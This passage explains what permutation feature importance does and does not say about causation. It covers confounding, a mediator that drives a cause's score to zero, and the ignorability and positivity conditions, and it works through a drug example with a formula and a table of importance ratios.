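Fisher and colleagues describe shuffling an input as an intervention whose effect on the model's performance we measure. The score is therefore causal in the limited sense that it shows how shuffling the input affects the predictions. It doesn't show how the outcome would respond if someone changed the real thing that the input measures.

Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a disease from its symptoms. The symptoms may be excellent predictors, and each may add information that the others lack, but treating them doesn't cure the disease. Conditional and removal importance also can't show whether changing an input would change the outcome.

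A cause can also score zero. Suppose smoking damages the lungs only through tar deposits, and the model is given accurate measurements of both smoking and tar. Once we know the amount of tar, smoking adds no information about lung damage, so the best predictor doesn't use it, even though quitting would still protect the lungs.

Fisher and colleagues prove that the score does reflect causal effects under narrow conditions. The feature is a treatment that each person either receives or doesn't, and the other features describe people before treatment. The model must predict the true average outcome for every combination of treatment and other features. The proof also needs two standard assumptions from causal inference:

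- **Conditional ignorability.** Among people with the same other features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.
- **Positivity.** Everyone has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, whatever their other features.

By squared error, the importance ratio is then

ratio = 1 + (Var(T) / V) × the sum, over the treated and the untreated, of (average effect² + variance of the effect).

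Here T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and V is the average variance of the outcome that the treatment and the other features leave unexplained. The variance of the effect measures how much the average effect differs between people with different features.

Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, V is 100, and a trial assigns the drug at random. The ratio depends on how many people receive it:

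| Share treated | Var(T) | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 percent | 0.0099 | 1.02 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 1 |

The last row violates the positivity assumption, but the ratio must be 1 because shuffling changes nothing when everyone has the same value. The drug is equally effective in all three cases, so a low score may mean only that nearly everyone received it or that few people did.

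The ratio would also be 1.5 if half the people received the drug and it lowered blood pressure by 10 points in one recognisable half of the patients and raised it by 10 in the other, making its average effect zero. A doctor would need to know which patients the drug helps, and can't tell that from the score.

Outside randomised trials, ignorability is often the hardest condition to meet. If doctors give a useless drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the data don't record how sick each patient was, the drug will help a model predict who dies. Shuffling the drug column will then raise the model's error, even though the drug has no effect on survival.
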